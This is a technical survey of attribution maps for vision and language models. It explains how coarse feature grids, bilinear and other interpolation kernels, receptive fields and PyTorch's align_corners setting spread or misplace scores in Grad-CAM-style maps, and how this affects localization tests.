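# Resolution, interpolation and leakage artifacts in attribution maps for vision and language models

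## Attribution maps and the grids they are computed on

An attribution map is a set of scores, one for each part of a model's input, meant to measure how much that part contributed to a particular output. In an image classifier, the parts are pixels or small square patches. In a language model, they are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers use the maps to debug networks, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) suggests that doctors could use them to learn which part of a medical image led a network to its prediction. The paper defines attribution for a network $F$, an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and a baseline $x'$, which is an input that represents the absence of information, such as a black image. An attribution is a vector $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$. The definition doesn't specify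 what "contribution" means, and attribution methods differ in how they define it.

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) illustrate class-specific maps with a photograph of a dog and a cat. The classifier scores every class, including "boxer" and "tiger cat", and each class has its own map. If the network recognises the cat from the cat's own pixels, a good map for "tiger cat" is high on the cat and low on the dog. Their maps separated the two animals but, as they acknowledge, were too coarse to show why the network predicted "tiger cat" in particular. The cat's stripes became visible only after they multiplied the coarse map by a second, pixel-level map.

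Maps of text work the same way. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, use the fragment "the key to the cabinets", after which a model has to predict whether the verb will be singular or plural. The verb must agree with "key", and the plural "cabinets" is a distractor. The map is a row of five scores, one per word, and it should peak at "key" if the model solves the task properly.

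For five words, five scores give enough detail. Getting enough detail for the photograph is harder because several popular methods compute their scores deep inside the network, where as few as 49 positions represent 50,176 pixels. Software then stretches those scores over the image.

### From 224 pixels to 7 cells or 14 patches

ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, is a convolutional network: most of its layers slide a small window of weights over their input and compute one output at each stop. The stride is the step between stops. With a stride of 2 a layer stops at every second position, so its output has half the width and half the height. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), He, Zhang and colleagues specify five such halvings for a 224 × 224 image:

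| Stage of ResNet-50 | Output grid | Pixels between neighbouring cells | Receptive field (pixels per side) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 convolution, stride 2 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 × 3 max pooling, stride 2 | 56 × 56 | 4 | 11 |
| conv2 (3 blocks) | 56 × 56 | 4 | 35 |
| conv3 (4 blocks) | 28 × 28 | 8 | 99 |
| conv4 (6 blocks) | 14 × 14 | 16 | 291 |
| conv5 (3 blocks) | 7 × 7 | 32 | 483 |

A cell is one position in such a grid. It holds one number for each channel, where a channel is the output of one learned filter. A cell in the last layer holds 2,048 numbers.

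The receptive field of a cell is the set of all input pixels that can change its value. A layer with a window $k$ positions wide, on a grid with cells $s$ pixels apart, widens the field by $(k-1)s$ pixels. Each block of ResNet-50 contains one 3 × 3 convolution, so each of the three blocks in conv5 adds 2 × 32 = 64 pixels. The figure of 483 applies when the stride of each later stage is in its first 1 × 1 convolution. If the stride is in the 3 × 3 convolution, the total is 427.

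A receptive field of 427 or 483 pixels is far larger than the 224 × 224 image. A cell's footprint is the block of pixels that shows its score when software enlarges the map without blending. For a 7 × 7 map, the footprint is 32 × 32 pixels, or about 2 percent of the image, but the cell's value can depend on all or nearly all of the image. With a 483-pixel field, each of the 49 cells covers the full image. With a 427-pixel field, the receptive fields of cells along the top and left edges stop about ten pixels short of the opposite side. A cell's receptive field is also off-centre from its footprint, because the usual symmetric padding centres the field on the footprint's top left corner.

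A vision transformer reduces resolution in one step. The model in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into squares of $P \times P$ pixels, giving $N = HW/P^2$ patches. ViT-B/16 has $P = 16$, so a 224 × 224 image becomes 14 × 14 = 196 patches. A linear map turns the 768 colour values of each patch into a vector, the patch token, and the model adds a learned code for the patch's position. It also puts an extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. The grid stays at 14 × 14 through all twelve layers, after which the classifier reads only the class token.

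A patch token's footprint is 16 × 16 pixels, which is also its receptive field before the first layer. Self-attention in that layer replaces each token's vector with a mixture that may draw on every other token, so any pixel can then affect any position. A ResNet needs dozens of layers to reach this point.

Coarse grids persist in newer transformers. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran 13 attribution methods on eight networks. The hierarchical transformers among them merge patches at successive stages and, like ResNet-50, ended on a 7 × 7 grid. Language models don't merge tokens this way, so a text of $n$ tokens has $n$ positions in every layer.

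### Methods that score the input directly

The simplest method takes the derivative of the class score with respect to the image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear classifier, $S_c(I) = w_c^\top I + b_c$, where the size of each weight tells you how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function with weights

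$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

Every pixel has three colour values and therefore three derivatives. Simonyan and colleagues keep the derivative with the largest magnitude. The result is the input gradient, or saliency map, with one score per pixel on the full 224 × 224 grid.

The gradient measures how fast the output would change if the pixel changed a little. Multiplying it by the pixel's value gives gradient times input, $x_i \, \partial S_c / \partial x_i$. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, interpret this product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. These scores are also computed on the pixel grid. Text requires one more step because a token enters the model as a vector of hundreds of numbers, each with its own derivative. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on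 the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the two common ways to pool these derivatives into one score per token: take the length of the gradient vector, or take its dot product with the token's vector.

Both methods fail where the network's response has gone flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU is the function that replaces negative values by zero. Between the baseline $x' = 0$ and the input $x = 2$ the output rises from 0 to 1, and it stops rising at $x = 1$. The gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, so $x$ receives no score although nothing else could have caused the change. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input:

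$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha .$$

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in $F$. In general, the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. The method computes a score for each pixel in an image, or each embedding dimension in text. The original paper also argued that the method is the only one of its kind to satisfy certain axioms, but other researchers found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) have since proved uniqueness from other sets of axioms in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*.

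Layer-wise relevance propagation also ends at single pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the output $f(x)$ as a quantity of relevance and pass it down the network layer by layer without changing the total. A neuron $k$ with relevance $R_k$ gives its input $i$ the share

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}},$$

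where $a_i$ is the activation of input $i$ and $w_{ik}$ the weight of its connection. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron with relevance 8, they receive 6 and 2. A constant total is no guarantee of sensible shares, and Bach and colleagues show this themselves with a toy rule that conserves relevance and yet gives all inputs the same sign. Shrikumar and colleagues proved that in networks with piecewise linear activations, once the bias terms count in the denominator, the rule above reduces to gradient times input.

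Occlusion needs no access to the network's internals. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered part of an image with a grey square, recorded the probability of the correct class, moved the square and repeated. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes moving the square by a fixed step, which produces a grid of scores, one for each position. A 32-pixel square that moves 16 pixels at a time has 13 positions across a 224-pixel image, which gives 169 scores. The equivalent for text is to delete one token at a time. A drop in probability is fairly direct evidence that the covered part mattered, but Sundararajan and colleagues caution that in all such tests the output may also fall because the altered image is unlike any in the training data.

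### Methods that score an internal grid

Class activation mapping, or CAM, works on networks that average each channel of the last convolutional grid over all positions and then apply a single linear layer. Write $f_k(p)$ for the value of channel $k$ at cell $p$ and $w_{ck}$ for the weight of that channel for class $c$. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, leave out the constant factor of the average and swap the order of two sums:

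$$S_c = \sum_k w_{ck} \sum_p f_k(p) = \sum_p \underbrace{\sum_k w_{ck} \, f_k(p)}_{M_c(p)} .$$

The map is $M_c$. Its cells add up to the class score exactly, with no approximation anywhere.

The map is exact only at the level of cells. To get values for pixels, Zhou and colleagues enlarge it to the size of the image, because each unit responds to some pattern within its receptive field. That would justify the enlargement if the receptive field were about as large as the cell's footprint, but in a network like ResNet-50 it is so much larger that the pattern could be anywhere in the image.

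Zhou and colleagues noticed that the grid matters and called its size the mapping resolution. GoogLeNet, an earlier convolutional classifier, ends with a 7 × 7 grid. When they removed its last layers to get a 14 × 14 grid, localization error (counting the five highest-scoring classes) fell from 49.3 to 43.0 percent, while classification error rose from 11.3 to 13.2 percent. They attribute the original network's worse localization to its 7 × 7 grid. That is plausible, but the modified network also gained a new convolutional layer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the grid.

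Grad-CAM extends the idea to networks without CAM's special ending. Selvaraju and colleagues choose a convolutional layer with feature maps $A^k$, compute the gradient of the class score $y^c$ with respect to every cell, and average these gradients over the $Z$ cells to get one weight per channel:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

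The weighted sum has the resolution of the chosen layer, and the ReLU keeps only the cells with positive values, which count as evidence for the class. Bilinear interpolation then enlarges the map so that it can be laid over pixel-level detail, blending neighbouring cells in the process.

Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients loses no information on the last grid of ResNet-50. The network ends in an average and one linear layer, so the gradient of the class score with respect to a channel is the same at all 49 cells, and Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM apart from a constant factor and the ReLU. In a network such as VGG, which has fully connected layers after the last grid, the gradient can differ from cell to cell, and averaging discards those differences.

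To adapt the method to vision transformers, Nishankar and colleagues leave out the class token and arrange the 196 patch tokens of ViT-B/16 as a 14 × 14 grid. The classifier uses only the class token, so the patch tokens that leave the last layer do not affect its output and have no gradient. The usual approach is therefore to use the values that enter the last layer.

Attention rollout dispenses with gradients and follows the attention weights. In each layer $\ell$ these weights form a matrix $A^{(\ell)}$ whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$. Abnar and Zuidema average the matrix over the layer's attention heads, mix it with the identity matrix $I$, because each layer also adds a token's old vector to its new one, and multiply through all $L$ layers:

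$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2} A^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \hat{A}^{(L-1)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(1)} .$$

For ViT-B/16, the class token's row of $R$ holds one score per patch, again on the 14 × 14 grid. For text, there is one score per token. The formula doesn't include a class, so the map is the same for every class, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out. For the photograph of the dog and the cat, "boxer" and "tiger cat" would share one map. The product also leaves out everything in a layer except the attention weights, which is why *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as a description of propagation through attention and makes no claim about how the hidden vectors evolve.

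### When a score counts as spurious

Sundararajan and colleagues' Sensitivity(b) axiom requires zero attribution to any variable that the network's function does not depend on. In the strict sense, leakage is a violation of this axiom, meaning a nonzero score on an input that cannot affect the output. Exact input gradients never leak, because the derivative with respect to an ignored variable is zero everywhere. Gradient times input and integrated gradients never leak for the same reason. CAM and Grad-CAM can leak at the pixel level, because their enlargement step does not account for which pixels each cell depends on.

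Leakage in the strict sense is hard to demonstrate because it requires inputs that provably do not affect the output. In an unmodified ResNet-50, the receptive fields rule out almost no inputs, so researchers have to build a network or an image for the purpose. Text generators are an easy case because they compute each prediction only from the current and earlier positions, so any score on a later token is leakage.

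Most complaints about misplaced scores use "spurious" in a looser sense, for any score that falls outside the labelled object. This is easy to measure. Nishankar and colleagues computed the share of the total score that lies inside the object's exact outline, for six gradient and CAM methods on eight networks. A random map would have a share of 0.18, and no method averaged more than 0.60 on any network.

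The remaining 40 percent may be correct attribution rather than error, because a classifier may use the background. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, give the example of a car classifier that relies on the highway behind the car, since the two appear together in the training pictures and nothing in ordinary training discourages the shortcut. A map of that classifier ought to mark the road. Sundararajan and colleagues found score on the leaf under a cabbage butterfly and suggested that the context may contribute to the prediction. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs, of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face changed the network's answer to "tennis ball", so the ball's pixels carried evidence for that label. Which object counts as the labelled one therefore depends on which class the map is meant to explain.

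The loose test also errs in the other direction. A map that covers the car neatly passes it, even if the network looked up its answer from the road. So a score off the object is at most a reason to investigate, and the case for an artifact has to come from leakage in the strict sense or from a known mechanism that moves scores around. Five such mechanisms are candidates:

- Interpolation, the blending of known values to fill in a larger grid, carries part of each cell's score onto the footprints of its neighbours.
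- Receptive fields larger than footprints allow a cell to respond to one part of the image while the map displays its score over another.
- Channel weights shared across positions, as in Grad-CAM, can credit a channel at places where the rest of the network ignores it, which a later method called HiResCAM avoids by weighting each cell separately.
- Sampling patterns in gradients arise because strided and pooling layers draw on some input positions more than others, so that a regular grid can appear in maps that have a score for every pixel.
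- Context mixing moves information between tokens through attention, so that a score computed for a position in a late layer may belong to a different token from the one that started there.

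## How enlarging a coarse map spreads its scores

Interpolation is the easiest of these mechanisms to study because it happens after the network has finished running. It enlarges a small grid of scores, 7 × 7 for a ResNet-50, to a 224 × 224 map using a fixed formula that doesn't depend on the image or the model. You can therefore work out by hand exactly how it spreads the scores.

Getreuer (2011), in *Linear Methods for Image Interpolation*, defines interpolation as finding a function that passes through the known samples and approximates the underlying function they came from, which is an attempt to reverse subsampling. An attribution map doesn't quite fit this definition because the network never computed a finer map from which the 49 values were sampled, so the enlarged map has no original to approximate.

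### Inserting zeros and filling them in

*Interpretable and Frugal Learning Systems Employing Multiresolution Pyramids and Volterra Kernels* (2026) describes enlargement as inserting zeros between the samples and then applying a low-pass filter to fill them in. For example, if a row of three cells has scores 0, 8 and 4, enlarging it fourfold first gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0, 4, followed by three more zeros. The filter then replaces each number with a copy of a fixed shape, the interpolation kernel, scaled by that number, and adds up the copies. With a triangular kernel (weights ¼, ½, ¾, 1, ¾, ½, ¼), the stretch from the first cell to the third becomes 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4. With a box kernel of four ones, each score repeats four times.

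In general, let $s_m$ be the score of cell $m$ and $T$ the distance between cells, here 32 pixels. The value at pixel $n$ is

$$u(n) = \sum_m s_m \, \psi\!\left(\frac{n - c_m}{T}\right), \qquad c_m = Tm + \frac{T-1}{2},$$

where $\psi$ is the kernel and $c_m$ is the centre of the cell's footprint. For a two-dimensional map, the software usually does this along one axis and then along the other. The two-dimensional kernel is then a product of two one-dimensional ones, which is cheap to compute, as *Design of Low-Artifact Interpolation Kernels by Means of Computer Algebra* (2021) notes.

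Four kernels matter for attribution maps:

- Nearest-neighbour: $\psi(x) = 1$ for $|x| < \tfrac12$ and 0 elsewhere. Each cell fills its own footprint and nothing else.
- Bilinear: $\psi(x) = 1 - |x|$ for $|x| < 1$. The weight falls to zero at the centre of the next cell.
- Bicubic: $\psi(x) = 1.25|x|^3 - 2.25|x|^2 + 1$ for $|x| \le 1$, and $-0.75\,(|x|-1)(2-|x|)^2$ for $1 < |x| < 2$. These are the coefficients in PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library.
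- Gaussian: $\psi(x) = e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}$, which never quite reaches zero.

The first three equal 1 at $x = 0$ and 0 at every other whole number, so they reproduce the original score at each cell's centre. The Gaussian doesn't reproduce these scores, so it is a blur and not an interpolation in Getreuer's sense.

The bicubic kernel is negative between one and two cells from its centre, reaching about −0.11, so it can create negative scores from a map that has none. A thread on PyTorch's user forum, *nn.Upsample behavior change from 1.1.0 to 1.9.0*, shows a 3 × 3 grid with values between 0 and 4 that ranges from −0.44 to 4.14 after twofold enlargement. Bicubic enlargement can therefore reintroduce negative scores after Grad-CAM has removed them with a ReLU. A common last step is to rescale the map to run from 0 to 1. In the forum example, this would raise a score of exactly zero to about 0.1,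 so an empty background would look faintly relevant.

The choice of interpolation kernel usually makes little visible difference. In *Winsor-CAM*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared kernels on six networks and found bicubic maps almost indistinguishable from bilinear ones.

### What 49 cells can represent

The sampling theorem gives the limit on how much detail a grid can hold. If a signal contains only frequencies below $1/(2T)$, samples taken $T$ apart determine it completely. This bound, the Nyquist limit, is one cycle per two samples. With cells 32 pixels apart, the limit is one cycle per 64 pixels, or three and a half cycles across a 224-pixel image. A 7 × 7 map can just about alternate between high and low from one cell to the next, which is too coarse to represent a cat's stripes.

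So any finer detail in the enlarged map must come from the kernel. You can see how by looking at frequencies, measured here in cycles per cell. A wave with frequency $f$ and a wave with frequency $f + 1$ have identical values at every cell. Once zeros fill the space between the cells, nothing distinguishes the two waves, and the enlarged grid contains both, along with further copies at $f + 2$, $f + 3$ and so on, and mirror images at $1 - f$, $2 - f$ and so on. These false copies are what engineers call imaging. (The same effect turns up in gradients, where strided layers insert the zeros.) Convolution with the kernel multiplies each frequency by the kernel's Fourier transform $\Psi(f)$:

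$$\Psi_{\text{nearest}}(f) = \frac{\sin \pi f}{\pi f}, \qquad \Psi_{\text{bilinear}}(f) = \left(\frac{\sin \pi f}{\pi f}\right)^{2}, \qquad \Psi_{\text{Gauss}}(f) = e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2},$$

with the Gaussian scaled to leave a constant map unchanged. An ideal low-pass filter would keep everything below ½ and remove everything above it. Its kernel has infinite width and oscillates around zero, so software uses approximations.

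Suppose the scores rise and fall in a wave that repeats every four cells, which is 128 pixels on a 7 × 7 map. The wave's frequency is ¼ cycle per cell, and its lowest false copy is at ¾, a ripple that repeats every 43 pixels. The values in the table come from the formulas above, with a Gaussian whose standard deviation is two cells.

| Kernel | Cells that affect each pixel | Share of a cell's score in its own footprint | Amplitude kept of the four-cell wave | Amplitude of the false ripple |
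|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 100% | 90% | 30% |
| Bilinear | 4 | 56% | 81% | 9% |
| Bicubic | 16 | 73% (net) | 99% | 1% |
| Gaussian | all | 4% | 0.7% | almost 0 |

Nearest-neighbour enlargement moves no score out of the footprint but adds the most false detail, in the form of staircase edges. The bilinear kernel suppresses most of that detail but spreads some of the score outside the footprint. The bicubic kernel suppresses more of the detail and spreads less of the score, but it produces negative scores. The Gaussian kernel removes nearly all of a pattern that the cells can represent well.

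The Nyquist limit applies to the map, not to all the positional information in the network. Each cell of a ResNet-50 holds 2,048 numbers, and some of them may well encode where in the cell's neighbourhood a feature lies. CAM and Grad-CAM add these numbers up into one score per cell, which discards any such information before the map is enlarged.

*CAMERAS* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2021) expresses the same problem as a count. A 7 × 7 map is 1,024 times smaller than the image, so interpolation generates 99.9 percent of the values in the final Grad-CAM map. (With PyTorch's default settings the figure is arguably higher, because the centres of the cells fall between pixels.) The count is correct, but it doesn't measure error. If importance varied slowly across the image, 49 samples could be enough to recover it, and the other 50,127 values would be redundant. *AnchorUp* (Horikawa, Toida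 and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this from a neighbouring field. It observes that bilinear interpolation already reproduces the smooth regions of high-resolution feature maps, and that the parts it misses are mostly edges and fine detail. However, people often want an attribution map to show edges.

### One active cell

Suppose a 7 × 7 map has a score of 1 in one interior cell and zero in the other 48, and is enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels. Nearest-neighbour enlargement turns the scored cell into a uniform square of 32 × 32 pixels. Bilinear enlargement turns it into a peak that slopes down to zero at the centres of the neighbouring cells, so it covers 64 × 64 pixels, four times the area of the square.

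How much of the score stays at home? Along one axis, the kernel is a triangle of height 1 that reaches from −1 to 1, with a total area of 1. The cell's footprint runs from −½ to ½, and the area above it is

$$\int_{-1/2}^{1/2} (1 - |x|)\,dx = \frac34 .$$

The remaining quarter is split equally between the two neighbours, ⅛ each. In two dimensions the shares multiply:

- The cell's own footprint keeps ¾ × ¾ = 56.25 percent.
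- The four neighbours that share a side receive ¾ × ⅛ each, or 9.4 percent.
- The four diagonal neighbours receive ⅛ × ⅛ each, or 1.6 percent.

In total, 44 percent of a cell's score lands outside its footprint. This share does not depend on cell size, so a 14 × 14 map spreads the same share of its scores, but only half as far. Cells at the border spread less because the software repeats the outermost values beyond the map's edge. A corner cell keeps about 77 percent of its score inside its footprint.

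Two neighbouring cells with equal scores spread equal amounts into each other, so a large uniform region looks the same after enlargement except near its boundary. Spreading matters most for small, isolated peaks, which readers are also most likely to notice.

With PyTorch's default settings, bilinear enlargement loses the position of the scores but preserves their total up to a constant factor. Every cell, including those at the border, contributes exactly 1,024 times its score to the sum over pixels. CAM's cell scores add up to the class score, so its pixel scores do too after division by 1,024.

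### Where the corners go

The formula for $c_m$ put the centre of the first cell at pixel 15.5, in the middle of its footprint. Some software puts it at pixel 0 instead. The documentation of PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.interpolate* describes both conventions, which an option called align_corners selects. When the option is off, the outer edges of the two grids coincide. When it is on, the centres of their corner pixels coincide, which stretches the cells' centres over the full width of the image:

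| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, option off (pixel) | 15.5 | 47.5 | 79.5 | 111.5 | 143.5 | 175.5 | 207.5 |
| Centre, option on (pixel) | 0 | 37.2 | 74.3 | 111.5 | 148.7 | 185.8 | 223 |

The central cell stays in place, while the outermost cells move by 15.5 pixels, half the width of a footprint. Corner cells move that far along both axes. This shift alone could move the peak off a small object near the border.

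Turning the option on also changes how much each cell contributes to the sum over pixels. The spacing between cells grows from 32 to about 37 pixels, and half of each outermost cell's kernel falls outside the image. A corner cell therefore contributes only about a quarter as much as an interior cell with the same score. The option has been off by default since version 0.4.0, according to a warning quoted in the forum thread, so the same code can produce different maps under different versions of the library.

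Both conventions shift scores away from the centres of their cells' receptive fields. In a ResNet-50 with the usual padding, those centres are at pixels 0, 32, 64 and so on, up to 192. With the option off, which is the default, every score appears about 16 pixels too far right and 16 pixels too low. With the option on, the shift grows from zero at the first cell to 31 pixels at the last.

### The square blocks on Swin, PVT and MaxViT

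In their August 2026 benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues noticed square blocks in the Grad-CAM maps of three transformers, Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S. They argue convincingly that the blocks come from the coarse 7 × 7 grid on which all three models end. Swin's attention, which works within local windows that shift from layer to layer, is an unlikely cause because PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S have no shifted windows and show the same or stronger blocks. The blocks also appear with Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights the channels differently.

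Their account of the details is harder to accept. They write that the edges of the blocks coincide with the boundaries of the cells, and also that the maps are bilinear. A nearest-neighbour map does jump at the boundaries, between pixels 31 and 32, 63 and 64, and so on. A bilinear map has no jumps at all, and at the boundaries it isn't even bent. Between two neighbouring centres it is a straight line with slope $(s_{m+1} - s_m)/32$, and the boundary lies halfway along that line. The slope changes only at the centres, by

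$$\frac{s_{m+1} - 2s_m + s_{m-1}}{32}.$$

The creases of a bilinear map therefore form a grid that is offset from the cell boundaries by half a cell in each direction.

At least two explanations could reconcile this with what they saw. One is that the pictures may include a nearest-neighbour step between the computation and the page, although Wall and colleagues point out that the usual Grad-CAM libraries use bilinear interpolation by default. The other is the colour scale. If a cell with a score of 1 lies next to a cell with a score of 0, the bilinear map passes through 0.5 exactly at their boundary. A colour scale that changes from warm to cool around its midpoint will show an edge there, even though the scores change gradually.

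Subtracting each value in one row of the enlarged map from the next would show whether the map was enlarged with nearest-neighbour or bilinear interpolation. In a nearest-neighbour map, the differences are zero except at the cell boundaries. In a bilinear map, they are constant over stretches of 32 pixels and change at the cell centres.

The formula for the creases may also explain why the blocks are more visible on some networks with a 7 × 7 grid than on others. A crease is large only where a cell's score differs sharply from the average of its two neighbours, so the grid is harder to see in a map whose scores change gradually than in one with isolated peaks. ResNet-50 has a 7 × 7 grid, but Nishankar and colleagues describe its maps as compact and centred on the object, without mentioning blocks. Nobody seems to have measured whether the three transformers' scores change more abruptly than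 ResNet-50's.

*Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (Kim, Koo and colleagues, 2020) reports that the same kernel also produces cross and rhombus patterns in the maps of VGG-16. The one-cell example accounts for the rhombus. The contour at half the peak's height satisfies $(1-|x|)(1-|y|) = \tfrac12$, a rhombus with slightly bulging sides. It touches the middle of each side of the footprint and cuts off the corners.

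### Is spread an error?

The 44 percent figure measures spread relative to the footprint, which is not necessarily the correct location, since the evidence behind a cell's score can lie almost anywhere in the image. For this reason, Mucsányi and colleagues call the enlargement of a CAM "not theoretically justified" with any kernel, though they add that the maps still do fairly well in tests. Wall and colleagues consider nearest-neighbour maps arguably more faithful to the network because they preserve the discrete grid. That is a good reason to look at these maps, but preserving the grid shows how the layer is laid out, not where the evidence is.

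Kim and colleagues make the opposite objection, that bilinear maps spread scores too little. They argue that a pixel should receive score from every cell it influences, but a bilinear kernel reaches only to the next cell. To measure this influence, they computed the gradient of VGG-16's last feature map with respect to the image and averaged it over many images. A two-dimensional Gaussian fits the average almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.99$), with standard deviations of 31.8 and 33.4 pixels. The cells are 16 pixels apart, so the standard deviation is about two cells, the value in the kernel table. They then used this Gaussian as the kernel and stated that their aim was not to increase the resolution.

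On this view, blur correctly shows that the location of the evidence is known only approximately. But the blur would be wide enough that a cell keeps only about 4 percent of its score within its own footprint, and the centre of the next cell receives 88 percent of the peak value.

The Gaussian kernel describes where a cell's evidence tends to come from over many images, so it can be wrong for a given image. The evidence may lie entirely to the left of the cell, and the kernel will still put half of the score on the right. The Gaussian kernel will mislead readers more often than the bilinear one if they take each pixel's score as that pixel's contribution, as attribution is defined, but less often if they use the map as a rough guide to location.

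Spread is acceptable as blur when the reader knows the kernel's width and reads the map accordingly. It becomes an error when someone treats the scores as measurements of single pixels, or when it carries score onto pixels that cannot affect the output, which is leakage in the strict sense. The bilinear kernel's width is also a poor measure of uncertainty because it depends only on the grid spacing, so two networks with the same grid but very different receptive fields get exactly the same blur.

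### Reading the edge of a hot region

In a map enlarged by bilinear interpolation, the position of a high-scoring region's outline depends on three things that have little to do with the image. People tend to read that outline as the outline of what the network used.

The threshold affects how large the highlighted region appears. In the one-cell example, the region above 50 percent of the peak covers about 630 pixels, and the region above 20 percent covers about 1,960. The nearest-neighbour version covers 1,024 pixels at either threshold. The colour scale has much the same effect, because readers see an edge wherever the colours change quickly.

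The position of the outline also depends on the neighbouring cells' scores. Suppose the hot cell has a score of 1, the next cell has a score of 0.2, and the threshold is 0.5. The interpolated score falls to the threshold 20 pixels from the hot cell's centre. If the neighbour's score rises to 0.4, that distance grows to 27 pixels. This 7-pixel shift reflects a change in the ratio of the two scores. Each score summarises a large part of the image, so the map cannot locate evidence to within 7 pixels.

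Alignment is the third, and it can move the outline by up to 15.5 pixels near the border.

Interpolation enlarges a coarse map without using the colours or textures in the photograph. *F-CAM* (2021) gives this as the reason that boundaries in the map don't match the object, and proposes a trained decoder in place of interpolation. If the edge of a high-scoring region in an interpolated map follows the edge of a dog to within a few pixels, the match is due to chance or to the dog being about the right size.

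Within each square between four cell centres, a bilinear function reaches its maximum at a corner, so the highest value of the whole map always lies next to one of the 49 centres. If that cell is at the border, the peak is a small plateau that extends to the edge of the image. A peak on the dog's nose could equally well come from anything within 16 pixels of it, even if the receptive field were no larger than the footprint.

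How much the enlargement method matters depends on how the map is used. For ResNet-50, Wall and colleagues found a negligible difference in the average overlap between the thresholded Grad-CAM map and the object's true outline, which was 0.347 with nearest-neighbour enlargement and 0.354 with bilinear. In a pixel-removal test, however, Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, found an effect only half as large after changing the enlargement method. Wall and colleagues also warn that the choice of interpolation can bias how detailed or precise a map looks, and recommend using the same interpolation for all methods in a comparison.

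A reader may conclude from an edge that the cells on one side scored higher than those on the other. For a 7 × 7 map, this locates the change to within about one cell, or 32 pixels, but only if each cell responds mainly to the part of the image beneath it. Displaying the 49 scores as plain squares next to the smooth version helps show which parts of an outline come from the network and which come from the kernel. An edge that appears only in the smooth version comes from the kernel.

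## How map resolution affects the tests of attribution

Nobody knows the correct attribution map for a real photograph and network, so researchers test maps indirectly. They check whether the scores fall on the labelled object, or they remove the high-scoring pixels and record how far the output drops. The results of both kinds of test depend on how smooth the map is, which depends largely on the grid on which the method computes its scores.

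### One map at two resolutions

A constructed example shows roughly how large the effect is. Suppose an object fills a square of 3 × 3 cells on a 7 × 7 grid, which is 18 percent of the image. In the fine map, each pixel's score is drawn at random from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.2 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The coarse map replaces each block of 32 × 32 pixels with its average. Averaging 1,024 scores reduces the standard deviation of the noise to about 0.03 but leaves the 0.2 difference in means unchanged. The coarse map is computed from the fine map alone, so it can't contain more information about the network.

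Three tests of localization are common:

- The pointing game counts a hit if the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. The result is the share of images with a hit.
- The energy-based pointing game uses the whole map. It is the share of the total score that lies on the object $O$, or $\sum_{i \in O} |a_i| \, / \sum_i |a_i|$.
- The grid pointing game joins $n \times n$ images of different classes into one picture and explains one of the classes. It is the share of the positive score that lies on that class's image. A uniform map gets $1/n^2$.

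These are the two maps' scores, with the coarse map shown as plain squares. In the grid test, the pixels with the higher mean fill one image of a 2 × 2 grid.

| Test | Uninformative map | Fine map | Coarse map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 0.18 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Energy-based pointing game | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Grid pointing game | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.84 |

The fine map fails the pointing game about two times in three, because the highest of its 50,176 noisy scores is usually in the background, which has more pixels. It also does badly on the other two tests, because noise anywhere in the map adds to the total. In the coarse map, positive and negative noise have mostly cancelled out before testing.

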